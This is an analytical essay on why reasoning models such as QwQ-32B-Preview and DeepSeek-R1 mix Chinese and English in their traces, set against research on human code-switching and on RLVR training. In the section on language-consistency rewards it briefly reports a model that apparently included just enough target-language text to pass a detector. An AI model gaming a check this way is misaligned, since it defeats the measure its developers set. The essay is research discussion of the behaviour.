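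Liu and colleagues' result fits neither prediction well, but a later version of Green's model may explain it. To put one English word in a Chinese sentence, a speaker may have to suppress Chinese briefly and then reactivate it, while words from both languages compete for the same place in the sentence. If so, switching within a clause takes effort, and people with little attention to spare may avoid it. This explanation predates the experiment, but it weakens the claim that switching saves effort.

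Studies of people's switching habits don't settle the dispute. In one study reviewed by Özkara and colleagues, people who mostly insert single words or blend their languages closely were faster and more accurate at completing sentences with whatever word fitted best, but worse at ignoring interference. Two other studies linked close blending to better inhibition, which the theory had not predicted. In the French Canadian study, deliberate switching was associated with stronger inhibition and unintended switching with weaker inhibition. Some switches are probably failures of inhibition and others are not, so a total count would combine two kinds of switch that mental load could affect differently.

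### When the model is stuck

Li and colleagues report that QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes switches out of Chinese for more than a word or phrase. In one trace, the model writes in Chinese that the question may contain an error or that it may have misunderstood something, then continues in English with "perhaps the problem is to show that CD = 4". They suggest that the switch may be a strategy to "clear its mind" or to look for cues in the other language. They found the pattern mostly on harder problems, which the model often failed to solve even after switching.

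Either human account could fit this. English might have appeared because something that normally kept the trace in Chinese had weakened, or because the model had learned to try another language when the first wasn't working. The failures don't help much in choosing between the two accounts, because the problems were hard and the model would probably have failed many of them in Chinese too.

How strong the pattern is also remains unclear, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the model expressed doubt and stayed in Chinese. If it wrote "maybe I misunderstood" in Chinese a thousand times and switched to English after only 20 of them, being stuck would be a poor explanation for the switches.

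The same model also switches without apparent difficulty. The point (0, 3) is easy to convert to polar coordinates, but the published trace changes language more than 20 times, counting both directions. In a rare example of the reverse, the model switches to Chinese while answering an English question about an imaginary currency, which asks it to convert 56 "Drinkets" into "Trinkets". After working out the answer in English, it writes in Chinese that the consistent result is 6 Trinkets, then returns to English to say that this conclusion is safe.

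### Harder problems and longer traces

Hard problems produce longer traces, which give a model more chances to switch language. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching at each token, 39% of 500-token traces would contain a switch, compared with over 99% of 5,000-token traces. Harder problems would then seem to cause more mixing, even though the chance of switching at each token stayed the same.

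Li and colleagues divided the number of switches by the number of tokens, so that longer traces would not seem more mixed just because of their length. They found that QwQ-32B-Preview produced longer traces for harder Chinese problems. Longer traces had slightly more switches per token and a larger share of English tokens. They concluded that the model mixes languages more as a strategy for harder problems.

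They did not measure mixing against difficulty at a given length, however, so even their adjusted figures could rise without any effect of difficulty. As an invented example, suppose that a model answering a Chinese question has a 2% chance of switching to English after each Chinese sentence and an 8% chance of switching back after each English one, however hard the problem is. On average, about 8% of the sentences will be in English in traces of 10 sentences, and about 18% in traces of 100. The number of switches per 100 sentences will also rise, from 2.4 to 3.1. Both figures rise because every trace starts from Chinese, and a short one ends before much English has built up.

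This produces both of Li and colleagues' findings, including the small size of the increase in switching. Their traces may not work this way, but because they could, the findings are weak evidence that difficulty affects switching. The evidence is weaker still because one English token can make further English more likely, as Nie and colleagues showed in a chat model.

Length alone doesn't explain mixing either. On the same 500 problems, QwQ-32B-Preview's answers averaged 2,093 tokens for Chinese prompts and 2,224 for English ones, but only the Chinese prompts led to much mixing. When Li and colleagues cut traces off at 4,096 tokens, the later QwQ-32B wrote about twice as much as the preview version, yet a much smaller share of its output was in English.

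The difference between Chinese and English prompts can't support the inhibition account without a separate measure showing that English is the model's stronger language. On that account, a stronger language should need more suppression and escape it more often. Li and colleagues call English the model's "dominant or preferred language for reasoning", but they infer this from the direction of the switches, so it can't also explain them. Accuracy doesn't provide a clear measure of dominance, because the model solved nearly as many of the problems in Chinese as in English.

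### Seven levels of difficulty

Wang and colleagues varied difficulty more directly, with logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. The puzzles have two to eight characters, which gives seven levels of difficulty. The number of possible combinations of knights and knaves rises from four with two characters to 256 with eight.

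The researchers gave the puzzles to twelve models in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi and Japanese, and measured mixing with the same entropy measure they used for the school subjects. Mixing mostly rose with the number of characters in a puzzle, across models and languages. Because these puzzles need few formulas, problems with classifying symbols are a less likely explanation for this rise than for the differences between school subjects.

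For mathematics questions, Wang and colleagues report the following average entropy at each stage of education.

| Model | Elementary | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Most of the increase comes between elementary and high-school mathematics, when algebraic notation becomes common. QwQ-32B's entropy hardly changes between high-school and college mathematics, though college mathematics is surely harder. In chemistry, its entropy more than doubles between high school and college, from 0.20 to 0.44, while a smaller DeepSeek model's stays at 0.21. Difficulty may contribute to these differences, but the puzzles are better evidence of its effect.

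Even for the puzzles, Wang and colleagues report no adjustment for trace length. Their entropy measure uses shares of lines, so extra lines alone don't raise it, but the build-up of English in longer traces would. They also sampled tokens at random, which gives a long trace more opportunities to enter another language by chance and then stay there. Entropy could again rise without any switch inside a trace if the model answered more of the hard puzzles entirely in English.

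The researchers left out traces in which the model kept writing without reaching a final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B finished only 73% of the Hindi puzzles with eight characters. The missing traces may be the ones where it was most stuck, so the results provide little evidence about the sort of switch that Li and colleagues describe.

Wang and colleagues also read token predictions from each layer of the 70-billion-parameter model as it worked on Hindi puzzles, using a method similar to Nie and colleagues'. Latin script dominated most layers at every level of difficulty they show, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few layers. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose in both the layers and the traces, with correlations of about 0.9 between the two. But almost any two quantities that rise steadily over seven levels will be highly correlated. The increase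 in Latin script in the layers might even result from the English already in the trace.

A better test would hold length constant, for example by comparing only the first 300 tokens of traces for easy and hard puzzles. A researcher could also hold difficulty constant by having a model solve the same puzzle many times and checking whether its longer attempts contain more mixing. Long, easy tasks, such as adding 50 small numbers one at a time, would also help. If they produced as much mixing as hard puzzles with equally long traces, length would be the better explanation.

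### What load could mean in a model

A person's cognitive load depends on how much a task demands and how much capacity they have at that moment. Reasoning models are transformers, neural networks that pass every token through the same series of layers, so they do roughly the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one. Computation per token increases slightly as the text grows, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A harder problem mostly makes the model write more tokens, and each one adds computation, whereas a person with too much to do at once gets no extra capacity.

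Li and colleagues take efficiency to mean fewer tokens and a shorter context, which is the text the model has to take into account. A long context resembles mental load in one way, because the model gives each earlier token a weight and the weights add up to one, so a longer text spreads the same total over more tokens. But a Chinese trace doesn't depend on a distant instruction to stay in Chinese, because the most recent sentences are usually in Chinese. A long context should also burden the model when it reasons in English, where it almost never switches.

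Competition between possible next tokens is easier to measure than a model's equivalent of mental load, but it corresponds to a different part of the argument about humans. In a bilingual person, words from the two languages compete, and mental load leaves too little capacity to resolve that competition. A model always scores every token, so close competition doesn't reduce its capacity for other work.

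Puzzles with the same number of characters can be much harder for one model than for another. Averaged over the six languages, DeepSeek-R1 solved 98% of the puzzles with two characters and 93% of those with eight. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 31% to 6%. If difficulty causes mixing through something like mental load, mixing should depend on how hard a puzzle is for the particular model, not on how many characters it has. Comparing models at puzzle sizes where they are equally accurate could test this.

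Parts of the load argument have counterparts in a model. Both languages are available at every step. In Llama3-8B, which Nie and colleagues studied, English tokens were the most probable in the middle layers, and tokens in the correct language overtook them only later. This late change might correspond to inhibition of English, but it could equally be a boost to the correct language. Probabilities must add up to one, so if the correct language is Chinese, raising the score of every Chinese token lowers the probability of English just as suppressing English would.

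The claim about a limited resource has no known counterpart in models. A model's fixed amount of computation per token is a limit of sorts, but the argument holds only if language control and problem solving compete for it. When Nie and colleagues switched off neurons in Llama3-8B, the model's choice of language changed much more than its performance on other tasks, which is slight evidence against such competition. But those tasks were simple, and Llama3-8B is not a reasoning model.

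To look for such competition, a researcher could adapt the experiment on people by giving QwQ-32B-Preview the same Chinese problem with and without a list of digits to remember and report at the end. Digits belong to neither language, so the list itself shouldn't favour English. If English became more probable at the same points in the working, and more so with longer lists, the model would have something like a shared resource. If its accuracy fell but its language stayed the same, the extra task would have burdened its reasoning without weakening its control of language.

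## Which languages are mixed and where in the sentence

A person and a model could switch languages at the same words and still combine the languages in different ways. The form of a switch is also evidence about its cause. A speaker who lacks a word should replace only that word and build the rest of the sentence as usual. If control over language occasionally fails, English should replace function words such as "the" and "of" as well as nouns such as "basement". The choice of languages matters too, because people can only mix languages they know, and they usually mix ones their listener also knows.

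### Grammatical limits on switching

In 1980 the linguist Shana Poplack studied the speech of Puerto Ricans in New York and proposed the equivalence constraint, which allows a switch only where both languages put the surrounding words in the same order. The title of her paper contains an example, "Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish *y termino en español*" ("and finish in Spanish"). Both languages put "and" and the second clause after the first, so the constraint allows the switch. But English puts "white" before "house", while Spanish normally puts *blanca* after *casa*, so the constraint rules out a switch between the adjective and the noun, as in "a white *casa*".

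In Carol Myers-Scotton's matrix language frame model, from 1993, one language, called the matrix language, supplies the word order and the grammatical words and endings. The other supplies content words, or complete phrases of its own. The model allows 他每天swim ("he swims every day"), which has an English verb in a sentence whose matrix language is Chinese. It rules out 他每天swims because *-s* marks agreement with the subject. Agreement has to come from the matrix language, and Chinese verbs have none.

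Both proposals have exceptions. Persian puts the object before the verb and English puts it after, so Poplack's constraint should rule out a switch between verb and object, but Shahrzad Mahootian recorded Persian-English bilinguals switching there. Some speakers of Shona and English say *madays*, with a Shona plural prefix and an English plural ending on the same noun, and Myers-Scotton had to extend her model to cover such forms. *Code-Switching and Syntax* (Sterner and Teufel, 2025) reports that researchers have found counterexamples to every model of code-switching so far, so it is safer to treat these rules as strong tendencies.

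### Natural and altered sentences

Bilinguals may share a sense of where switches belong even if no theory fully describes it. To test this in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) collected real mixed sentences in 11 language pairs, nine from Twitter and two from recorded speech. They altered each sentence by translating a word next to the switch. In one original, 同学们会大概知道what they want to do in the future ("the students will probably know what they want to do in the future"), the English begins at "what". In the altered version, "know" replaces 知道, so the English begins one word earlier. The meaning and the number of switches stay the same.

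The participants had to say which of two sentences another bilingual had produced. Their accuracy ranged from 75.1% for French-English to 87.6% for Turkish-German, compared with 50% for guessing. For most language pairs, only one person judged the sentences. For German-English, three people judged each of 335 sentence pairs. All three chose the natural sentence in 205 cases and the altered one in 22.

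Some of this success may have come from spotting bad translations. Sterner and Teufel checked 100 German-English pairs, of which 84 contained genuine code-switching. In about a quarter of those, a processing error revealed which sentence had been altered. The task also doesn't test Poplack's constraint directly, since many of the altered sentences satisfy it. For example, "will probably know" has the same word order in English and in the Chinese sentence. The results mostly show which of the possible switches people favour.

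Sterner and Teufel then gave the sentences to language models and checked which version of each had the higher probability. In a second study, they trained a small network on 7,501 German-English pairs. Its input was the parts of speech and grammatical links in two single-language translations of each sentence, along with the language of each word in the original, but not the words themselves. The table shows how often people, two of Meta's Llama models and the network favoured the natural sentence.

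| Language pair | People | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 405 billion parameters | Syntax-only network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-English | 79.4% | 62.9% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Spanish-English | 85.1% | 64.1% | 75.9% | 72.1% |
| Turkish-German | 87.6% | 61.6% | 77.3% | 62.8% |
| Chinese-English | 79.6% | 66.2% | 67.7% | 66.7% |

Larger models generally did better, and the largest came fairly close to people in some language pairs, though none had special training for the task. When all three German-English judges preferred an altered sentence, the largest model usually gave that sentence the higher probability too. But size made no significant difference for Chinese-English, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also did poorly on that pair. Most of the evidence on language mixing in reasoning traces comes from Chinese and English, so we can't safely assume that the models share bilinguals'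 sense of where to switch between them.

In most language pairs, changing the language of a grammatical word, such as a pronoun or an auxiliary verb, changed the sentence's probability more than changing the language of a content word did. This broadly fits Myers-Scotton's view that the two kinds of word play different roles. However, Sterner and Teufel measured only the size of the change, not its direction, so their result does not show that the model puts grammatical words in the language a bilingual would choose.

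The syntax-only network matched people on German-English, the pair it was trained on. It did worse on the other pairs, especially the two from recorded speech. When Sterner and Teufel scrambled the language labels, it still chose correctly 56.8% of the time, so the altered sentences contained some clue other than the position of the switch. The network was also no more confident about sentences on which people agreed. Grammar is therefore enough to identify many natural switches, but people may identify them in another way.

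### Recognising a mixed sentence and writing one

Someone can recognise natural Spanish-English mixing without ever speaking that way. Similarly, a model can give the natural sentence a higher probability than the altered one even if both are far less probable than a sentence entirely in Chinese. The model would then do well on the test but almost never produce either sentence.

In *ChiEngMixBench*, Yang, Wang and Luo (2026) found a mismatch between the probabilities models give to English terms inside Chinese sentences and the language the models write in. They took sentences from Chinese technical forums and made 1,706 pairs that differed only in whether a term was in Chinese or English. In the nine open-weight models they tested this way, the English term was more probable in at most 21.6% of the pairs, although "API" was more probable in English in every model. But when they asked models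 to write in the style of Chinese experts, who mix in English terms, several models trained to follow instructions tended to write entirely in English.

Yang and colleagues consider the models' choice of terms consistent with Myers-Scotton's theory. Their test could hardly have contradicted it, because they had put every English term into a Chinese sentence themselves. They scored the models' own writing on the share of English, the number of switches, the style and the form of the terms, none of which would reveal a misplaced verb ending.

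The published examples from QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning traces are a little more informative, because the model wrote those sentences itself. In 因为除法会undefined, the English adjective comes directly after 会 ("will"). Chinese allows this, as in 会冷 ("will be cold"), but English needs "be" in between. So the phrase follows Chinese grammar with an English word inserted, as Myers-Scotton's model predicts. It doesn't fit Poplack's constraint very well, but she and her colleagues later argued that many single foreign words are borrowings, which the constraint doesn't cover. "The ratio of 相似 triangles" fits both theories, because both languages put "similar" before the noun and the plural ending comes from English, the matrix language.

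These phrases look like ordinary bilingual insertions, but they are only two examples, from work that did not check grammar. Chinese and English also share much of their basic word order, so even a word inserted at random would often fit. Relative clauses would be a harder test, because English puts "that passes through the origin" after "the line", whereas Chinese puts it before. Hindi and Japanese normally put the verb at the end, so traces that mix either of them with English would have many more places where a switch could break one language's word order.

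### Arabic questions and Chinese reasoning

Lin and Jurgens found that models look less like people in their choice of languages, based on a collection of 7,000 traces from 15 models. They classify the mixing by its function (what a switch does, such as translating or quoting), its form (which languages appear, how much of each, and where) and its coherence (whether the mixed text is natural and uses words correctly). To develop these categories, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash describe patterns in the traces, grouped the descriptions with software, and then organised the groups by hand using research on human code-switching. In a human check of 100 traces, Gemini's descriptions were plausible 85% of the time.

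The mixed traces were mainly in English for most prompt languages, but often mainly in Chinese for Arabic, Hindi and Thai. *Let's Think 一步一步*, a conference poster by Lin and Jurgens, shows one such trace. The question, in Arabic, is whether a young woman should take a job in another city. The model reasons in Chinese, quotes an Arabic phrase about her career, and gives its answer in the English format specified in the prompt.

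Lin and Jurgens find this surprising because Arabic, Hindi and Thai are unrelated to Chinese and use different scripts, and they might have expected models to mix languages that are similar or spoken in the same region. Similarity doesn't determine which languages people mix, though. Turkish and German are unrelated, but many people in Germany mix them because they and their friends speak both. Someone who knew Arabic and Chinese could mix those too. Doing so would be odd when answering a person who had given no sign of knowing Chinese, but a model writing a trace has no such listener.

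The models' training probably explains part of the pattern. Lin and Jurgens list nine of the 15 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, as supporting only English and Chinese. Such a model has two strong languages and could plausibly use either when given a Thai question. This doesn't explain why Thai questions led to Chinese but Swahili ones to English. Lin and Jurgens didn't run every model on every set of questions, so that difference may partly reflect which models answered which questions.

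### Switching to a stronger language

In many traces, the model translates parts of the question into a language with more training data, or quotes them in the original, as the s1 models did with Japanese questions. Lin and Jurgens compare this to compensatory switching, in which people use their stronger language to make up for weakness in the other, and cite a study of children learning two languages by Schächinger Tenés and colleagues (2023). For instance, a child who can't explain something in German may continue in Italian.

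The comparison is reasonable for a model that has seen little Thai. But Lin and Jurgens don't test whether weakness in the prompt language causes the switching. If it does, a model should switch less as its command of that language improves, and it should usually switch to its strongest language. Compensation for a weaker language is also a poor explanation for the mixing in QwQ-32B-Preview, which was about as good at mathematics in Chinese as in English.

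A training experiment by Lin and Jurgens provides some indirect evidence. They gave three smaller reasoning models extra training on one of six tasks, in languages ranging from Hindi to Yoruba. Training on translating ordinary sentences into English had the broadest effect on how the models mixed languages. It raised by about 45% the odds that a model would reason in a different language from the prompt. Accuracy didn't improve overall, but it rose by 1.7 percentage points in the four languages with the least training data, Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba.

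The larger benefit for weaker languages is what we would expect if switching to English compensates for weakness. However, each training example had a prompt in another language followed directly by English text, so the training may simply have made the models more likely to write in English after such a prompt, whether or not they performed poorly in its language.

### Accurate, fluent and dense mixing

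Lin and Jurgens also examined whether particular forms of mixing were associated with correct answers. They had another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, rate each mixed trace from 1 to 3 for accuracy (whether the switched words have the right meaning) and for fluency (whether the mixed text is natural and easy to follow). Traces for Burmese prompts, for example, scored high on fluency but lower on accuracy.

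Answers were correct more often when the language mixing was more accurate, and less often when it was more fluent. The same pattern appeared in a later set of 80,532 responses from the three smaller models and their retrained versions. In that set, a rise of one standard deviation in mixing accuracy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2, and the same rise in fluency multiplied them by about 0.93. For a question that the model would otherwise get right half the time, the chance of a correct answer would be about 54.5% after that rise in accuracy and 48% after that rise in fluency.

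The fluency effect is small and depends on a rough measure. The researchers compared the fluency ratings with published scores for 5,000 mixed texts and found a correlation of 0.45 overall and 0.37 for Chinese-English. They report no such check for the accuracy ratings. The regression included both ratings, so the fluency result compares traces with equal accuracy ratings. If the two ratings tend to rise together, fluency could have a negative effect in the regression even if fluent traces were not worse overall.

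Their earlier work suggested the opposite. The 2025 poster reports that more fluent switching helped in languages with little training data, and the abstract of *Let's Think 一步一步* suggests that more human-like mixing "may boost model performance". The poster shows a trace scored 5 out of 5 for fluency, whereas the 2026 paper uses a three-point scale. The earlier claim also concerned only languages with little data, while the later figures combine all the languages in each set. Either difference could have contributed to the reversal, but the 2026 paper neither mentions the earlier result nor explains why the results differ. Until someone explains this, there is little basis for saying that natural-sounding mixing helps or harms a model's reasoning.

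The 2026 paper also seems to make two different claims about dense switching, meaning frequent changes of language relative to the text's length. The abstract links it to incorrect answers, but the analysis of the original 7,000 traces found no significant effect. The link comes from the 80,532 later responses, where a rise of one standard deviation in density went with about 10% lower odds of a correct answer. In those same responses, a more even balance between languages went with correct answers. Both findings can hold because a trace can be half Hindi and half English with only one switch. Winata and colleagues had found that denser mixing went with better answers, but they measured mixing in the questions, not the reasoning.

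Lin and Jurgens also tried to influence the mixing by training models on examples. Some models learned from traces in which a stronger model had mixed languages on its own, and others from traces in which half of the steps, chosen at random, were in English and the rest in another language. If the placement of switches matters, the first group should have done better. Neither group's accuracy changed significantly, but the training hardly changed how the models mixed languages, so the experiment doesn't show whether placement matters.

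## What a switch is for

The cause of a switch can differ from its use. A student may type "basement" because the English word came to mind first. Other students who rent in Pittsburgh may then understand the post more easily, because they use the same word with their landlords, but the writer may never have thought about that. To show that people or models switch *in order to* achieve something, a researcher has to show that the switch achieves it and that they would switch less if it didn't.

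### Switching for a listener

Bilingual people switch languages to quote someone in the original language, to add context, or to repeat a phrase for emphasis, according to earlier research that Lin and Jurgens cite. They may also switch to warn a listener that something unexpected is coming, as Myslín and Levy's guessing game suggests.

A switch can also mark a relationship. Jan-Petter Blom and John Gumperz, who studied a Norwegian village in the early 1960s, noticed that clerks and visitors in the local administration office exchanged greetings and family news in dialect, then did their business in standard Norwegian. Both understood both varieties, so neither needed to switch to be understood. The switch marked the point where they stopped talking as neighbours and began talking as an official and a member of the public.

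Linguists call the way speakers fit their speech to their listeners "audience design", a term from Allan Bell. For her book *Language Shift* (1979), the anthropologist Susan Gal studied which language people used with different listeners in Oberwart, an Austrian town where many people spoke Hungarian and German. She found that the choice depended heavily on the listener. People were most likely to use Hungarian with God and their grandparents' generation, and German with officials and doctors. Her study is more about the language people chose for a whole conversation than about switches within a sentence. Nobody needs to follow a prayer, so habit or the standing of the language must explain the choice there.

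No one is listening to a reasoning trace in this sense, but it is easy to explain one as if someone were. Li and colleagues print a trace in which their classifier made the model write "elegant" instead of 优雅 in a Chinese sentence about looking for a more elegant method. They suggest that calling a solution elegant can sound immodest in Chinese, and that the English word avoids the awkwardness. That explanation would make sense for a student talking to a teacher, but the classifier was trained on whether switches led to correct answers, and nothing in its training concerned modesty.

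### Bilinguals working alone

A closer human comparison is a bilingual person working through a problem in private. The linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele surveyed more than a thousand multilingual adults and found that most did mental arithmetic mainly in their first language, though those who often used a language they had learned later were more likely to calculate in it too. Philip Clarkson interviewed Vietnamese-Australian primary-school pupils about how they had solved mathematics problems, and some said they had switched between Vietnamese and English. By their own account, then, people sometimes switch even without a listener.

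It is harder to say whether this helps them. A pupil who remembers using Vietnamese can't know whether English would have worked as well, and people may not notice every change of language in their own thoughts. The best reason to expect a benefit is that Spelke and Tsivkin's bilinguals recalled exact numbers better in the language they had learned them in, but they were not free to switch during the experiment.

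The classroom study that Li and colleagues cite on switching and mental effort, by Hanna Lehti-Eklund (2013), is about students who switched to their first language during "repair". This is conversation analysts' term for how people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, as when someone stops to ask what a word means. The "problem solving" in the study's title therefore mostly means solving problems in the conversation, and a student who asks a classmate for a word also has a listener. The study is good evidence that a first language is a resource for learners, but weak evidence that switching would help someone who already speaks both languages well to solve an equation.

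### Where the models get the habit

Models learn to mix languages during training, so researchers can look for the stage at which it starts. A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then usually trains it to imitate good answers and to produce answers that people prefer. RLVR, which rewards correct final answers, comes later. Li and colleagues compared models from different stages on the Chinese version of MATH500. They prompted the models from earlier stages to write out long reasoning so that all the answers would be of similar length.

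| Model | Latest main stage of training | Answers with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Imitation and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
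| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

The drop after the imitation stage makes sense, because the answers people write and prefer are mostly in one language. Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR then brings the mixing back and greatly increases it. They call this preliminary, because models at different stages also differ in other ways. Developers usually give an RLVR model further imitation training as well, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

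The DeepSeek models fit the conclusion less well. R1-Zero's language mixing led DeepSeek to introduce a reward for keeping to one language, yet R1, which received that reward, makes far more switches than R1-Zero. Li and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding may be responsible. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), warns that greedy decoding makes long reasoning more repetitive and makes results vary a lot between versions of a model. If a trace gets stuck repeating a sentence that contains one English word, every repetition adds two switches.

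Which model mixes more also depends on whether we count switches or the share of tokens outside Chinese. If the averages cover all 500 problems, R1-Zero's mixed answers contain about two switches each, compared with about 16 for R1. But a larger share of R1-Zero's tokens is outside Chinese. R1-Zero seems to switch out of Chinese rarely but for longer stretches, whereas R1 inserts single words.

R1-Zero is also the wrong model to compare with DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek trained it directly from the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without the imitation stage. The base model switched languages in 32.2% of its answers, so on these figures RLVR reduced mixing. Li and colleagues reasonably set that figure aside because the base model rambled and produced irrelevant text, but this leaves no usable baseline for R1-Zero.

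### How a reward could increase mixing

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then computes the answer's advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of four answers are correct and earn 1 point each while the others earn nothing, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only the correct answers happen to contain English, training makes English more likely, along with everything else in those answers.

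Li and colleagues looked for this in successive versions of Tina-Open-RS1, a small model that other researchers had trained with GRPO from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They gave it English problems from MATH500 and compared the average scores of answers that mixed languages with those of answers that didn't.

| Training step | Share of answers that mix | Score, mixed answers | Score, single-language answers |
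|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none |

Up to step 800, this is what we would expect if the reward were driving the increase. Li and colleagues write that mixed answers "consistently" scored higher, but at step 1,200 the mixed answers scored lower, and mixing still rose to 100%. The sample also seems small. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 64, and if that is the sample size, the single-language score at step 1,200 comes from only nine answers.

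It is also strange that this model mixed languages in all its answers to English problems. The larger models in the comparison of training stages almost never did so, including two that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The model's small size, 1.5 billion parameters, may explain the difference, but its results are uncertain evidence of why QwQ-32B-Preview puts English into Chinese.

Even a reliable difference in score wouldn't show that the switches helped. With enough attempts from the same point, GRPO shouldn't favour a word that doesn't affect the result, because that word will lead to success as often as the alternatives. But training uses a limited number of attempts, and what the model learns from one text also affects what it writes in others. English could become more common because it tends to accompany something useful, such as checking a result.

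*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes an artificial case of a language spreading in this way. The researchers first trained a model on about 2,000 school science questions of two kinds, A and B, so that it sometimes reasoned in English and sometimes in Chinese, with a different pattern of answers for each language. They then rewarded correct answers to the B questions only. The model came to reason in Chinese more often on both the B questions and the unrewarded A questions, although the reward never depended on the language. Chinese does not make school science easier, but the earlier training had linked it to the answers that were later rewarded.

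Models can also acquire mixing without any reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek made a set of smaller models by training existing ones to imitate R1's output. On the knights-and-knaves puzzles, Wang and colleagues found higher average language entropy in the three imitators they compared than in the models those were built on. For the largest, it rose from 0.07 to 0.23. On Chinese puzzles, though, the 32-billion-parameter model's entropy fell from 0.26 to 0.09. An imitator may switch languages only because it copied the switching from R1, whatever use it had there.

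### A reward for keeping to one language

The most nearly controlled evidence on RLVR comes from DeepSeek's attempt to stop the mixing. During R1's training, the developers added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

For a Chinese question, a 1,000-word trace with 50 words in English would get a reward of 0.95, compared with 1 for a trace entirely in Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* reports training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. This is stronger evidence that RLVR increases mixing than the comparison of finished models, though the model had already learned to imitate R1-style traces.

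The reward reduced performance less than later papers imply. Li and colleagues, who study mathematics, cite a drop in performance as a reason to think that mixing languages helps reasoning. But in DeepSeek's test, performance in mathematics was comparable with and without the reward, and only coding got slightly worse. The developers accepted this because people prefer traces they can read.

The pressure to avoid English depends on the problem. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a correct answer with a little English scores 1.95 and a wrong one in pure Chinese scores 1, so getting the answer right matters far more. But if all four answers in a group are correct, two with 2 points and two with 1.95, their advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. A few English words now count as heavily as a wrong answer did before. The pressure should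 therefore be strongest on problems that the model always solves or always fails.

In some ways this resembles a social norm. A bilingual child whose teacher frowns at every English word in a Chinese lesson also learns to avoid them for other people's sake, though doing so may make speaking harder. But the norms of bilingual communities vary with the setting. The same child can mix languages freely with friends in the playground, and might sound stiff or unfriendly by refusing to. DeepSeek's reward doesn't depend on who will read the trace, so it doesn't teach the model when mixing would be welcome.

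People sometimes follow the letter of a norm and ignore its purpose, and models can do something similar. *Think Natively* (2025) uses a stricter reward, which takes away a point unless a language detector finds only the question's language in both the working and the answer. A second reward favours working that agrees with an English version. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that when a model trained with both rewards was supposed to reason in the target language, its reasoning was often poor and full of Chinese and English words. The researchers think it had learned to include just enough of the target language to get past the detector. DeepSeek's reward would be harder to satisfy this way because it measures the share of words in the target language.

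Rewards of this kind also make it difficult to learn from what current models do. The reasoning models Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 were also trained with one, according to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026). If a model trained this way rarely mixes languages, we can't conclude that mixing was of no use to it.

### Forbidding English

To test whether mixing languages helps, a researcher has to change only the amount of mixing. Li and colleagues tried this with constrained decoding. They barred QwQ-32B-Preview from choosing English tokens, so at each step it had to take the most probable remaining token. Accuracy on the Chinese MATH500 problems fell from 90.6% to about 85%, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0017).

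This is the strongest evidence that mixing is useful to any of these models. But besides removing English, the restriction overrides the model's first choice every time it acts, and makes the model continue from text it wouldn't have written. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this might reduce accuracy by itself. The restriction also removes stock phrases such as "wait a minute", and if the model checks its work less often without them, accuracy could fall for a reason that has little to do with English as a language.

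A fair control would override the model just as often without changing the language. For each English token the software bars, it could instead bar the most probable token at a similar point in a Chinese sentence, so that the model had to use another Chinese word. If accuracy also fell by about five points, the English would have had no special value. There is some reason to expect a smaller fall, because overriding the model's choices doesn't always do harm. The model solved more of the gaokao problems under the same restriction.

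The scores also suggest that switching partly into English may simply give the model part of the advantage of its stronger language for these problems, with no extra gain from combining English and Chinese. The model did best on English prompts, where it hardly mixes languages, solving 92.6% of the same problems. If it can solve about 85% in Chinese alone, then its 90.6% on Chinese prompts already includes help from English.

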